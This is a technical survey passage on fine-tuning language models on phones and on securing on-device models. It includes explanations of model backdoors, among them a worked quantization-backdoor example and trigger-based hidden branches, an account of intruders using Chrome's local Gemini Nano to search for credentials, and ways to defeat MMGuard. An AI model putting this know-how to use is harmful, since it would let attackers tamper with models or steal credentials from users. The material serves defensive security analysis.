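In the forward pass, the GPU adds up products along a group of 64 quantized weights that share a scale, so it can apply the scale once at the end of the group. The backward pass reads the same matrix in the other direction, where each successive weight belongs to a different group and has a different scale, so it needs a different kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU). MLX contained a fast kernel for this direction, but it read from the wrong memory locations and no other part of the software called it. MLX used a slower, general-purpose kernel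 instead.

The researchers repaired the fast kernel, which cut training time on the 405-record history from 2.55 to 1.74 hours (a factor of 1.47) and energy use from 39.3 to 26.2 kJ (a third). The loss curve barely changed. MLX now includes the repair. Of ten other programs for running or training models, only ExecuTorch had a fast kernel for this purpose, added in July 2026.

Software for NPUs has the same gap. Qualcomm's NPU software supported only inference, so Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote their own backward kernels for it in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*. With these kernels, a training step on a OnePlus 13T ran four times as fast on the NPU as their optimized version did on the CPU.

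### Training at the temperature limit

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and a phone without a fan can get rid of only a few watts continuously. When the chip gets too hot, the operating system lowers the chip's clock frequency, which is called thermal throttling. The essay test on the iPhone 16 Pro showed throttling over minutes, whereas training keeps the chip busy for hours.

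The iPhone 17 Pro started at 166 training tokens per second and, in the plugged-in runs, slowed to a steady 83 to 89. Half of the slowdown happened within about six minutes, and the phone was close to its final speed after 32 to 38 minutes. A developer who times only the first few minutes would expect a run to take about half as long as it really does.

Pausing to let the phone cool did not help. With a one-second pause after every step, the phone completed about 91 percent as many steps per hour as it did when training continuously. It completed 78 percent as many with three-second pauses, and 88 percent as many when it rested for two minutes after every ten minutes of training. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency, so a short, fast burst probably uses more energy for each calculation and gets less done for the same amount of heat.

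After an hour of training, the phone regained 95 percent of its lost speed within six minutes of stopping. The four-level thermal indicator that iOS provides to apps took 26 minutes to return to normal, so an app that waits for it wastes about 20 minutes.

Some phones need pauses to cool down. Under constant load without a cooler, a OnePlus 15 reached Android's "severe" thermal level after about 18 minutes. Zheng and colleagues set their software to pause at the "moderate" level and resume once the phone had cooled. The software paused 81 times in 3.2 hours and averaged 27 tokens per second, about half its speed with an external cooler.

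### The energy cost of one user's history

Because the phone settles at a steady speed and a steady 4 watts, time and energy depend almost entirely on the number of tokens. Each training token took about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules. The examples in the 405-record history averaged about 530 tokens, so three passes give

405 × 3 × 530 ≈ 644,000 tokens.

At 0.04 joules and 0.01 seconds each, the estimated total is 25.8 kJ, or 46 percent of the iPhone's 55.6 kJ battery, over 1.8 hours. The measured run used 26.2 kJ and took 1.74 hours. These energy figures exclude the 0.26 watts that the phone draws with the screen on and no training. Including that draw brings the total to almost exactly half a charge.

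The 987 records in that history averaged about 790 tokens, so three passes came to 2.35 million tokens and would need 94 kJ, or 1.7 full charges. Even if the records had been the same length as the earlier ones, three passes would have taken 1.57 million tokens and 63 kJ, more than a full battery. Starting from a full battery, the phone shut down after 3.6 hours, having completed 1,640 of 2,961 steps. When plugged in, it finished in a little over seven hours.

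Whether a run finishes can depend on the battery's starting charge. Fine-tuning on a 550-record history finished when the phone started fully charged, but when it started at 85 percent, the phone shut down twice, once with 20 of 1,650 steps left.

Putting adapters on only the last 24 of the 36 blocks made training on the phone 34 to 45 percent faster, because the backward pass can stop at the first block that has an adapter. In a server test on tagging movies, this lowered accuracy from 48.8 to 47.6 percent. Reducing the adapters' rank from 32 to 8 made training only about a tenth faster.

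### Whether the adapters helped

The obvious alternative to training is retrieval, which finds the user's most relevant past records and puts them in the prompt. Retrieval can use a new record immediately, but it makes every prompt longer and can include only a few records.

Geyko and colleagues first compared retrieval with the task adapter, which was trained on many users' records. On movie tagging, where the model picks the tag a particular user would give a film, the original model with retrieval was right 27.8 percent of the time. The task adapter without retrieval was right 46.8 percent of the time, and the two together reached 54.7 percent. The combination also did best on all six other tasks. This shows that fine-tuning adds to retrieval, but the adapter in this comparison contained nothing about the individual user.

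A second experiment, with different users and prompts, tested the personal adapters. For 100 users, the phone trained the adapters and answered the test questions. The task adapter with one retrieved record scored 36.6 percent, and adding the personal adapter raised the score to 48.6 percent. Server training raised it from 36.1 to 48.8 percent, so the phone did about as well. In a server test, adapters trained on another user's history added only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from training on the user's own history.

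The 12-point gain overstates the benefit for a typical user because users with long histories contributed more of the questions. The average gain per user was 2.7 points. Users with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points on average, while the eight users with 100 or more gained 17. Users with fewer records also needed less training time. The median user's 36 records took about three minutes.

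Movie tagging was the only task tested entirely on the phone, and it had by far the largest gain from personal adapters on the server. The adapters added less than one point to the scores for news categorization and headline writing, and slightly lowered those for paraphrasing tweets and writing scholarly titles. The hours-long runs on the iPhone used rating prediction, for which the benchmark has only about one test question per user. On the server, personal adapters reduced the average error on that task from 0.223 to 0.205 points on the five-point scale, which is weak evidence that training a rating adapter is worth half a battery charge.

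The server in this comparison used the same 4-bit weights as the phone, so the test doesn't show how much the 4-bit format itself reduces quality. The loss may vary a lot between models. Zheng and colleagues found that 4-bit weights caused a 98 percent error in the gradient for Qwen3.5-4B. Much of this error arose in the model's recurrent layers, which SmolLM3 doesn't have. These layers carry a running state from token to token and pass any error along with it. Zheng and colleagues reduced the error to 9.6 percent in their own system by keeping the recurrent layers at 16 bits and the rest at 8.

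### Training with less memory

*Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, 2025) describes MeBP, a method from Apple that needs far less memory than the runs on the iPhone 17 Pro. Like those runs, it combines LoRA, 4-bit weights and checkpointing, but it leaves the frozen weights in flash storage. The phone loads and decompresses one block's weights when it needs them, then discards them from memory. It also moves the checkpoints to flash.

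Training a 3-billion-weight model on 256-token examples used 662 MB of memory on an iPhone 15 Pro Max with 8 GB of RAM. Each step took 18 seconds, or about 14 tokens per second. At that speed, training on the 405-record history would take more than 12 hours. The older chip accounts for some of the difference, but decompressing the weights alone took 36 percent of the forward pass.

Zeroth-order training avoids the backward pass altogether. Its best-known version, MeZO, picks a random direction in which to change all the trainable weights at once. It takes a tiny step in that direction and measures the loss, then takes the same step in the opposite direction and measures again. The difference shows the slope:

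slope = (loss after the forward step − loss after the backward step) / (2 × step size)

If the step size is 0.001 and the losses are 2.3004 and 2.3000, the slope is 0.2. The loss rises in the chosen direction, so MeZO moves the weights a little the opposite way and picks a new direction. It needs only two forward passes per step and can store the random direction as a single seed. But each step gives one slope for millions of weights, whereas backpropagation gives one for each weight.

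MeZO looked promising at first. The 2024 survey *Mobile Edge Intelligence for Large Language Models* reports that it used a twelfth of the memory of ordinary fine-tuning and was competitive on 7 of 11 tasks. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Katti, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) argues that MeZO can fit a model at least twice as large in the same memory, because it stores only the weights and as little as one layer's activations, while full backpropagation stores weights, gradients and many layers' activations. In a test on yes-or-no questions, a 4-billion-weight model trained with MeZO reached 82 percent accuracy using 12.5 GB of memory, while a 0.6-billion-weight model trained with backpropagation reached 78 percent using 24 GB.

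That test ran on a data-centre GPU, and the smaller model did not use LoRA. LoRA and checkpointing leave few gradients and activations in memory, so MeZO has less to save. On the iPhone 15 Pro Max, MeZO needed 554 MB for the 3-billion-weight model, only 108 MB less than MeBP. Each MeZO step was faster, at 10.3 seconds, but Song and Tang found in server simulations that MeZO after 100,000 steps was still behind backpropagation after 1,000. At the measured speeds, and ignoring any slowdown from heat, 1,000 steps of MeBP would take five hours on the phone and 100,000 steps of MeZO almost twelve days.

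Movie tagging gave a similar result. Zheng and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight model that scored 31.8 percent before training. Up to 5,000 steps of MeZO on a desktop graphics card raised the score to 37.9 percent at best, whereas one pass through the data with backpropagation on the phone raised it to 59.0 percent. MeZO probably does better on yes-or-no questions because pretraining already provides most of what a model needs to answer them. The case for using MeZO to train personal adapters on a phone now looks weak.

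*MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is an Android framework that runs on the CPU, which makes it easier to use on different phones. The paper tests it on models with up to 1 billion weights. Like MeBP, it can move inactive weights to flash. It also splits each batch into smaller parts and computes attention one row at a time, so the phone never holds the full table of attention scores. On an iQOO 15, a 2025 phone, a half-billion-weight model took 26 hours and an estimated 76 kJ to train on a test of general knowledge. It scored 47.4 percent, compared with 47.5 percent after the same training on a server. A 1-billion-weight model took 143 hours and used 8.2 GB.

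| Method | Phone and model size | Peak memory | Training speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geyko and colleagues | iPhone 17 Pro, 3 billion | 2.4 GB at 256 tokens; 4.1 GB at 1,024 | 83–89 tokens/s once hot | Matched server training on movie tagging |
| MeBP (Song and Tang) | iPhone 15 Pro Max, 3 billion | 0.66 GB at 256 tokens | 14 tokens/s | Tested only in server simulations, where it beat MeZO |
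| MeZO (Song and Tang) | iPhone 15 Pro Max, 3 billion | 0.55 GB at 256 tokens | 25 tokens/s, but needs many more steps | Worse after 100 times as many steps |
| *MobileFineTuner* (Geng and colleagues) | iQOO 15, 0.5 billion | 2.9 GB at 128 tokens | Up to 69 tokens/s | Close to server training |
| NPU training (Zheng and colleagues) | OnePlus 13T, 4 billion | About 9 GB | 48–53 tokens/s with an external cooler | 58.9 percent, against 61.7 for server training |

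The speeds can't be compared directly because the phones, models and adapters differ. The NPU system handles the largest model, but it needs a phone with 16 GB of RAM. It also used 0.23 joules per token on a OnePlus 15, nearly six times as much as the iPhone used. At that rate, one of its nightly updates, with 1.48 million tokens, would take about 340 kJ, or six times the capacity of the iPhone's battery.

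A weak device can also share the work with a server. In *MobiLLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the device runs only the forward pass and sends compressed activations to a server, which trains a separate side network. The original records stay on the device, but an attacker may be able to reconstruct them from the activations, so this method protects privacy less than training entirely on the phone. The tests used laptops and small developer boards rather than phones.

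### Background limits and older phones

Training an adapter isn't urgent, so the best time to do it would be overnight, while the phone is charging with its screen off. iOS does not allow this on the iPhone 17 Pro. Apple provides a way for background tasks to request the GPU, but the phone reports that it doesn't support it. Ordinary background tasks lose the GPU within seconds of the user leaving the app, and iOS limits them to minutes. The training app therefore has to stay open with the screen on, for 1.7 hours with the shortest rating history and more than seven hours with the longest. The app could save its progress after every step, but it could resume only when the user reopened it.

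Android lets an app continue long-running work after the user switches to another app, so the NPU system can train in the background and give way when the user needs the phone. It saves its state after every adapter update. In tests, interrupted runs produced exactly the same adapter as uninterrupted ones. For three months, Geng and colleagues had 28 students use a health assistant that trained at night on their smartwatch data. GPT-5.5 rated the fine-tuned assistant's answers above the original model's.

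Training while the phone charges produces heat, which slows the charging. *MobileFineTuner* can pause after each training step when the battery is below a chosen level. In a test with a threshold of 80 percent, the phone stayed cooler and reached a full charge sooner.

Older phones have less memory. On a phone with 8 GB of RAM, an app can rely on about 2 GB. The method that worked on the iPhone 17 Pro would fit in that space only with examples of up to about 64 tokens, which is too short for most reviews or emails. MeBP does fit, but it requires an A17 Pro chip or newer, which excludes every iPhone from before 2023.

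Android phones of that age can train smaller models. On two Huawei phones with 8 GB of RAM, several models with fewer than 1 billion weights ran out of memory until Geng and colleagues turned on their memory-saving measures. The number of weights did not reliably predict which models would fit. Gemma 3 270M needed all four measures, while the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B needed only two, because Gemma's bigger vocabulary means its output layer takes more memory to train. On one of the Huawei phones, the Qwen model took 55 seconds for an update on eight short examples, against 15 seconds on the iQOO 15. Each update covers at most 1,024 tokens, so training on a history as long as the iPhone's 405 records would take the Huawei phone nearly ten hours, even though the model is a sixth the size of the iPhone's.

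## How stored models are copied, altered and misused

The owner of a phone that runs or fine-tunes a model has the model file, and many developers don't encrypt it. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Of the 1,468 apps that ran a model on the phone, 602 (41 percent) had unencrypted models.

### Model files that anyone can open

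On Google Play, 26 percent of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66 percent on 360 Mobile Assistant, the larger of the Chinese stores in the sample. Much of the difference is probably due to suppliers, because many of the Chinese apps used face-recognition models from companies such as SenseTime, whose software can encrypt models for customers.

In a later survey, *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 model files, many of them duplicates, with 3,000 distinct models in total. They could still read 49 percent of all the files and 34 percent of the distinct models. These are percentages of models, while the earlier 41 percent is a percentage of apps, so comparing them doesn't show whether protection got better or worse.

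Decrypting a 1 MB model took 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone, so encryption adds little delay for models of this size. Nayan and colleagues suspect that developers skip it because most available tools work with only one vendor's products or one machine-learning framework.

Encryption was rarer still in the sample for *THEMIS*, a watermarking study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They searched 63,121 Google Play apps, mostly in categories where image recognition is common, and found 403 with models in Google's .tflite format. These apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. Most of the models were smaller than 30 MB, so the surveys provide little evidence of how developers protect language models.

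The makers of phone operating systems also leave models readable. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's systems for phones, tablets, computers and televisions, counting copies on different systems separately. They could read the weights directly in 368 of the files. The rest aren't necessarily encrypted, because the scanning program couldn't interpret every format. Quantization offered no protection, since 8-bit weights are as easy to read as 32-bit ones. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers recovered the model in Google's SafetyCore from an Android phone's storage. SafetyCore is a system component that detects sensitive images.

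A thief who copies a model file can't always use it without also knowing how to prepare an input, such as what size an image should be, and what each output means. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues presented a tool that finds the app code that handles these steps and reuses it with the model. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the tool got 82.73 percent of the models running.

A working copy of a model can save a competitor a lot of money. Sun and colleagues cite a price of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence to one supplier's face-recognition software. They also found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, including one licence used in the apps of 12 companies.

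An attacker can also use a copy of a model to find inputs that fool it. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted publicly available models. In the study of Apple's models, a text-message filter sorted all 20 test messages correctly, but inserting invisible characters changed its answer on 13 of them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no paper on defending on-device models against misleading inputs, although about a third of the attack papers they reviewed concern such inputs.

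### Reading a decrypted model from memory

The owner of a rooted phone can read the weights once the app has decrypted them, and they are often fairly easy to find in memory. *Breaking SafetyCore* points out that most inference programs are open source, so an attacker can learn where an app passes the decrypted model to the program. The decrypted model is also usually in a standard format that a search program can recognize. An app that downloads its model each time and never stores it has the same weakness, because the model still ends up in memory.

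Sun and colleagues tried to copy running models from 82 apps that appeared to encrypt them. They got the model to run in 29 apps and copied it from 18, or 62 percent of those 29 (the paper prints 66 percent). In many of the other 53, they never reached the model, for example because the app required a local bank account. Because suppliers sell the same model to many customers, the models copied from the 18 apps were used in a total of 347 apps.

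A lending app encrypted each model separately, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too, but the extra layer didn't help because the decrypted models still appeared in memory. Most apps also failed to erase the decrypted copy after using it.

Nayan and colleagues, however, recovered no complete, usable copy when they used the same tool on ten encrypted models. Some apps blocked the tool, others required a foreign phone number or a bank account, and the tool had trouble identifying where a model began and ended in memory. Better tools seem to overcome many of these problems. In the watermarking study, an improved version recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted models, while the original recovered seven. Copying encrypted models therefore takes work on individual apps, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that a model is safe.

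Developers can also obfuscate a model, or rearrange it so that its structure and weights are hard to recognize. Huang and colleagues report that one such method, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights that an extraction tool could recover from 99 percent to 53 percent. It also increased memory use by 28 percent, which is a lot on a phone.

Another method, CustomDLCoder, turns the model into program code, so there is no separate model file to find. But researchers have built tools that reconstruct models from compiled programs. Obfuscation has a basic limit because the disguised model must still give the same answers as the original. Its parts must combine correctly while it runs, and an attacker can watch this happen. Attackers have even recovered weights that were disguised inside a TEE for use on an untrusted GPU, as a later section explains.

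### What power use and cache timing reveal

An attacker who can't read the memory may still get information through a side channel, such as the power the hardware draws or the time an operation takes. Different kinds of layers load the processor differently, so a model's power consumption rises and falls in a characteristic pattern. In the power attack mentioned earlier, Liu and Wang recorded these patterns for open-source models and used them to train a program that infers an unknown model's architecture from its power consumption.

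A cache attack spies on a running model with software instead of a power monitor. The cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and several programs may share it. When the model's calculations push a spying program's data out of the cache, that program waits longer the next time it needs the data. It can measure these delays to find out which parts of the cache the model is using and when. DeepCache, an attack described by Huang and colleagues, infers the types and settings of a model's layers this way. It works because compilers split calculations into blocks that fit the cache, and the blocks depend on the layer.

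These attacks need more access than a copied file provides. One requires measuring equipment at the device, and the other a program running on the same processor as the model. The measurements also vary between devices. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results of DeepSniffer, which infers a model's structure from memory traffic, but found that the tool failed on model files from real apps. DeepSteal, which tries to recover weights by disturbing memory, supported only four outdated types of hardware.

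An attacker who learns only a model's architecture can use it to build a surrogate model, a copy that performs about as well as the original even if its weights differ. The attacker gives the original many inputs, records its outputs and trains the surrogate to reproduce them. A phone's owner can run the phone's model on any number of inputs without being detected by a server. On a rooted phone, copying the weights from memory is usually simpler, so side channels matter most when a TEE hides the weights.

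### Changing how a model behaves

Someone who can write to a model file can change the model's answers, for example by adding a hidden branch. DeepPayload, an attack reviewed by Huang and colleagues, does this with a small detector that looks for a trigger, such as a particular pattern in an image. If the detector finds the trigger, the branch replaces the model's answer with the attacker's; otherwise the answer is unchanged. Ordinary tests don't reveal the change, but comparing the model's structure with the original's does.

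A quantization backdoor exploits rounding errors. The attacker chooses the weights so that the full-precision model behaves normally and the backdoor appears only after someone converts the model to 8 bits. For example, a trigger might activate three inputs with weights of 0.06, 0.06 and −0.12. These add up to zero, so the trigger has no effect. With a scale of 0.1, quantization rounds them to 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and the trigger adds 0.1 to the score of the attacker's chosen answer. The developer activates the backdoor by quantizing the model for the phone, so testing only the original model isn't enough.

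TYPHON attacks a stored model by changing selected weights without altering its structure. Mobile software treats model files as read-only and doesn't support training them, but the files themselves can be modified. TYPHON rebuilds the model in a writable form and calculates the changes without training. It can make the model less accurate, or add a backdoor that leaves answers to ordinary inputs unchanged. The difficult part is finding which of the model's many weights to change.

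Other attacks leave the finished model unchanged. One changes the app's code for resizing or rotating images, so the model receives distorted input. Another alters the training examples so that the model activates more of its units for each input. This doesn't reduce accuracy, and it increases energy use and running time only on chips that save work by skipping inactive units.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Why a simple check may miss it |
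|---|---|---|
| Hidden branch | The model file, a way to install the altered version on the victim's device, and a trigger in the input | Ordinary inputs get the usual answers |
| Quantization backdoor | Control over the model before the developer converts it, and a trigger in the input | The original passes its tests |
| Direct weight changes (TYPHON) | The model file and a way to install the altered version; a trigger if the change is a backdoor | The structure is the same, and most answers stay correct |
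| Altered image preparation | A way to install a modified app | The model's hash still matches |
| Higher energy use | Influence over the training data | Accuracy stays the same |

An attacker may find it harder to change a model file than to read it. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in a model that helps an iPhone decide which suggestions to show. This reversed its prediction on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. They did not see the system check the weights when it loaded them. The weight file is only 208 bytes long, so they changed a thirteenth of it. The result doesn't show that changing 16 bytes would be enough to subvert a large model.

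The researchers ran this test on a virtual iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed. An ordinary iPhone keeps the system's models on a sealed, read-only part of the storage. Even an attacker with full control of the running system can't write there, though one who controls the startup process can get past the seal. Restarting the test device also undid the change. The researchers did not report the weight finding to Apple. Apple replied to their reports of a crash and two leaks of internal names that none of them crossed a security boundary.

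Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks assume access an attacker rarely has. A backdoor can harm a victim only if the altered model is on the victim's phone and the trigger appears in the input, which the victim normally controls. A repackaged app is also easier to detect than a change inside the original.

This objection is convincing for attacks on someone else's private phone, but less so in two other cases. An attacker can put a trigger in a public place, such as on a road sign that other people's cameras will record. Sometimes the phone's owner also gains from a wrong answer. Of the apps with models that Sun and colleagues studied, 872 used them for liveness detection, which checks that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. If a bank relies on a result calculated entirely on the applicant's phone, a dishonest applicant controls both the model and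 the input.

### Using a browser's model against its owner

An intruder may be able to use a stored model without copying or altering it. Google's Chrome browser can install Gemini Nano, a 2 to 4 GB language model that can also process images, for features such as summarizing web pages. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) showed that an intruder who already has an ordinary user's rights on a computer can use this model to help search that computer.

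In one test, the model had to find files containing passwords or other credentials among many deliberate look-alikes. It found 93 percent of the files with credentials, but about a third of the files it flagged had none. In a simulated intrusion with several steps, it succeeded in 82 percent of trials (41 of 50) when given a written plan and 60 percent when given only a general goal. The model planned poorly but could follow instructions, and better versions will probably make fewer mistakes.

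Malware that relies on a cloud model needs an account that the provider can close, and it produces network traffic that a company can notice. Malware that uses a local model can't be stopped in either of these ways. Encrypting the weights or running the model in a TEE wouldn't help either, because the malware uses the model as it was designed to be used.

Google declined to change Chrome in response to the report. Chrome's security policy excludes attackers who can already run programs as the user, since they can do anything the user can. Whoever manages the computer must therefore deal with the problem. Fleshman and Lucas advise organizations to decide deliberately whether they need the model. Chrome's management settings can disable it completely, but this also disables the features and internal web applications that depend on it.

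Fleshman and Lucas suggest that organizations that keep the model watch for unusual activity on the computer itself, such as a script starting the browser, but they have not yet tested these warning signs on records from real organizations. They also suggest that browsers show when the model is in use, as they already do for the camera and microphone, and let companies see which websites use it.

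### Proving theft with a watermark

A watermark can help the owner prove that a model in another app is stolen, though it doesn't prevent copying. The tool THEMIS adds watermarks to finished models. The team designed it for app stores because many developers lack the expertise to add watermarks themselves. The team's first author also led the survey of attacks cited above.

The watermark is a backdoor intended to be harmless. The store chooses a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image, and a wrong answer for the model to give when the trigger appears. To test a suspect app, the store feeds it images with the trigger and counts how often it gives that answer. The store needs only the app's answers, so the check can work even if the thief has encrypted the model.

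Some unmarked models will give the chosen answer by chance, so the team compared 100 marked models with 100 unmarked ones and set the threshold at 40 percent. The marked models scored well above that and the unmarked ones well below.

To add the mark, THEMIS first makes the model writable. It then changes the last layer, which turns the features found by earlier layers into a score for each possible answer:

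scores = features × weights + bias

The model's answer is the one with the highest score. If an image of a stop sign gets 7 for "stop" and 1 for "keep left", the tool swaps the two scores for the version of the image with the trigger. It then uses a single calculation, instead of repeated training, to find the weights that come closest to producing the swapped scores for all the images with triggers.

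The store usually doesn't have the developer's training data, and the loss in accuracy depends on how much similar data it can find. The team tested three image-recognition architectures on four public datasets.

| Data available to the store | Accuracy lost | Trigger images that got the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the tool generates substitutes | 3.5–12.8 percentage points | 80–90% |
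| A tenth of the training data | 1.9–6.7 points | 87–95% |
| All the training data | 0.1–0.9 points | 93–99% |

*THEMIS* also reports a trial on the 403 Google Play apps, of which the tool successfully marked 327, or 81 percent. The others either blocked repackaging or used encryption the tool couldn't get past. The marking counted as successful if the app kept running and responded to the trigger. This test didn't measure how much accuracy the app lost.

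That omission matters for an app such as the skin-cancer detector in the sample, for which the store had no matching data. The mark also creates a risk. In the demonstration, the trigger made the detector label a melanoma as a benign growth, and anyone who learns the trigger could cause the same error.

A thief might try to remove the mark by training a surrogate model on the marked model's answers. The team tried three such methods, and the mark remained detectable in the surrogates. They did not test further training or pruning, which removes less important weights, because they considered phone models impossible to train. This argument is weak, since THEMIS itself makes the files writable, and Huang and colleagues describe a tool, REOM, that converts phone models back into a trainable form.

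A thief can also interfere with the watermark without removing it. Converting the model to another format, or changing its inputs and outputs within the app, may disrupt its response to the trigger while ordinary images still work. A suspect app could therefore contain a stolen model even if the check finds no watermark. The thief could also add a second watermark. THEMIS predicts, citing earlier research, that the first would survive, but the store would then need a dated record to show which came first.

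## MMGuard and Samsung Knox: tying a model to one application

A watermark helps only after someone has stolen the model. Application binding aims to make a stolen copy useless by letting the model work only when one authorised app calls it. The app may have to supply a secret before the model gives sensible answers, which hinders theft. It may also verify the model before running it, which hinders tampering.

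*MMGuard* (Hua, Li and Wang, 2021) describes a tool that adds both checks to a finished Android app. It is the only scheme Huang and colleagues list under this heading in their survey.

### How MMGuard locks a model

The developer gives MMGuard the app's installation package and a secret token, which is the app's signature by default. MMGuard hashes the token and uses the result to seed a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short secret into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same series. MMGuard generates one number for each weight in the layers it will protect, and together these numbers form the key.

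The tool subtracts the key from the weights and stores only the differences. It also gives each protected layer an extra input so the app can supply the key when the model runs. The protected layers are convolutions, which slide small filters across an image.

MMGuard then hashes the altered model file and writes the hash, the hashed token and the positions of the protected layers into a small file. Hua and colleagues intend the developer to keep the small file in TrustZone or on a server. Finally, MMGuard replaces the app's copy of TensorFlow, Google's software for running models, with a modified version and repacks the app. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model or change the app's own code.

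When the user first opens the AI feature, the modified library hashes the model file and stops if the result differs from the stored hash. For every inference, it regenerates the key and passes it to the protected layers, which add it to the stored numbers to restore the original weights.

A layer with four weights shows what happens without the right key. It receives the inputs 1 and 2 and calculates scores for "dog" and "cat". For each score, it multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the results. The key contains 0.9 and 0.5 for the dog weights, and −0.5 and 0.7 for the cat weights.

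| | Dog weights | Cat weights | Dog score | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or stored numbers plus the right key | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Stored numbers without a key | −0.3, −0.3 | 0.6, −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Stored numbers plus a wrong key (0.2, −0.6; 0.4, 0.1) | −0.1, −0.9 | 1.0, −0.3 | −1.9 | 0.4 |

The original layer outputs "dog", and the other two versions output "cat". With only two possible outputs, a wrong key could still produce the right one by chance. That is much less likely in a real network, where each layer passes its errors on to the next. In the paper's demonstration, the protected app recognized a table and chairs, but the stolen model labelled the same picture a purse. Hua and colleagues give no accuracy figures for models with a wrong key.

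### Start-up time and failures

Hua and colleagues timed five image-recognition models, running each 50 times. Protection added an average of 449 milliseconds to the start-up time. MobileNet had the smallest increase, from 244 to 356 milliseconds, and ResNet50 had the largest, from 1,388 to 2,340. Each inference took 2 to 16 milliseconds longer, an increase of at most 3 percent.

The start-up delay comes mainly from hashing the file and from its larger size. In these tests, MMGuard altered every convolution to hide which ones mattered, and stored a default value for each extra input. Each default has as many numbers as the layer has weights, so it roughly doubles the layer's size. Developers can reduce the delay by leaving out the defaults or protecting fewer layers.

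The tool automatically protected 37 of 58 Android apps with TensorFlow models. Huang and colleagues report 37 of 43, possibly from a longer version of the paper. MMGuard failed on some apps because it couldn't read the model, which might have been damaged, had a custom format or come from an unknown version of the software. Other models had no convolutions of the supported kind, for example because they classified text. Others used operations that the researchers' TensorFlow installation didn't recognize. Hua and colleagues expect that developers could fix most of these problems in their own apps.

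Language models would need a different version of the tool, since most of their weights are not in convolutions. Decoding could also be much slower, because MMGuard's method would require a key number for every protected weight at every token. An app could avoid the slowdown by restoring the weights once, when it loads the model, but they would stay unprotected in memory for the whole conversation.

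### Who can get around MMGuard

MMGuard can stop an attacker who has only the model file if the token is secret, but the default token may not be. Anyone can read the developer's signing certificate in an Android installation package. If the token comes from that certificate alone, an attacker who knows how MMGuard works can calculate the key. The developer can avoid this by using a random token and keeping it out of the package.

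Apps that adapt a public model may have another weakness. Developers often leave some of the model's layers unchanged, so an attacker who recognizes the model knows the original weights of those layers. Subtracting an unchanged layer's stored numbers from its original weights reveals its key. As Hua and colleagues describe the method, the generator starts from the same seed for every layer, so the other layers' keys would begin with the same numbers. Using a different seed for each layer would prevent this.

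MMGuard offers little protection against the owner of a rooted phone, because its checks run in code that the owner can alter. Huang and colleagues make this objection to model authorization in general. The owner can capture the key as the library supplies it, add it to the stored numbers and save an ordinary model that needs no key. The owner can also copy the restored weights from memory. To run an altered model, the owner can remove the instruction that stops the app when the hashes differ.

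Storing the token in TrustZone doesn't solve this, because the modified library runs in the normal world and needs the token to calculate the key. All copies of the app also use the same key, so one successful attack exposes the model in every copy.

Malware that controls the operating system can use the same methods, and MMGuard does not hide the user's photos or text from it. An attacker with physical access who can read the phone's RAM will also find the key and the restored weights there. MMGuard therefore stops only the weakest of the four attackers, though the others must do some work on each app.

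The hash check does catch someone who replaces the model file but leaves the code alone. It uses MD5, an old hash function for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. They have no practical way to match the hash of a file somebody else made, so the check still detects changes by outsiders. But a dishonest supplier could prepare a harmless model and a backdoored one with the same hash, then swap them after the developer has tested the harmless one.

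### Samsung's key chain

With Samsung's Knox ML Model Protection, the app neither held the key nor decided who could use it. Samsung introduced the feature in 2021 as part of its Knox security platform and discontinued it with Android 15, as Samsung's *End of support Knox ML Model Protection* announced.

The chain described in Samsung's *Securing ML models* began with a key pair called the Model Origin Key. Anyone with the public key could encrypt data, but only the private key could decrypt it. The private key came from a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that stores keys. Samsung built the public key into the encryption tool it gave developers.

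On the developer's computer, this tool generated a random root key for each model and derived two keys from it. One encrypted the weights, and the other produced an authentication code for the model's metadata, which included a policy listing the apps that could use the model. For each app, the policy gave the package name, the developer's signing key and the lowest permitted version. The tool then encrypted the root key with Samsung's public key and put everything into one package. According to Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, developers could publish this package openly because it didn't reveal the model.

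The phone had to obtain the private origin key once. A key server first required attestation that the request came from Samsung's Knox service on a genuine device. It then encrypted the origin key with a second key derived from the phone's hardware root key, and sent the encrypted key through an encrypted connection to a trusted applet, a small program inside TrustZone. The applet could use the origin key only if the phone had started with trusted firmware.

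When an app tried to load the model, the Knox service compared the app's package name, signing key and version with the policy. The applet checked the authentication code to detect any substituted policy that listed a different app. It then decrypted the root key, derived the key for the weights and returned that key to the Knox service. The service decrypted the weights and passed them to the processor that would run the model. The app received only a session for sending inputs and getting outputs, and the service checked on each call that the session belonged to that app.

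This was a clear improvement on MMGuard. The app never held the key or the weights, so altering its code didn't reveal them. The policy would also have rejected a repackaged app, because it would have had a different signing key.

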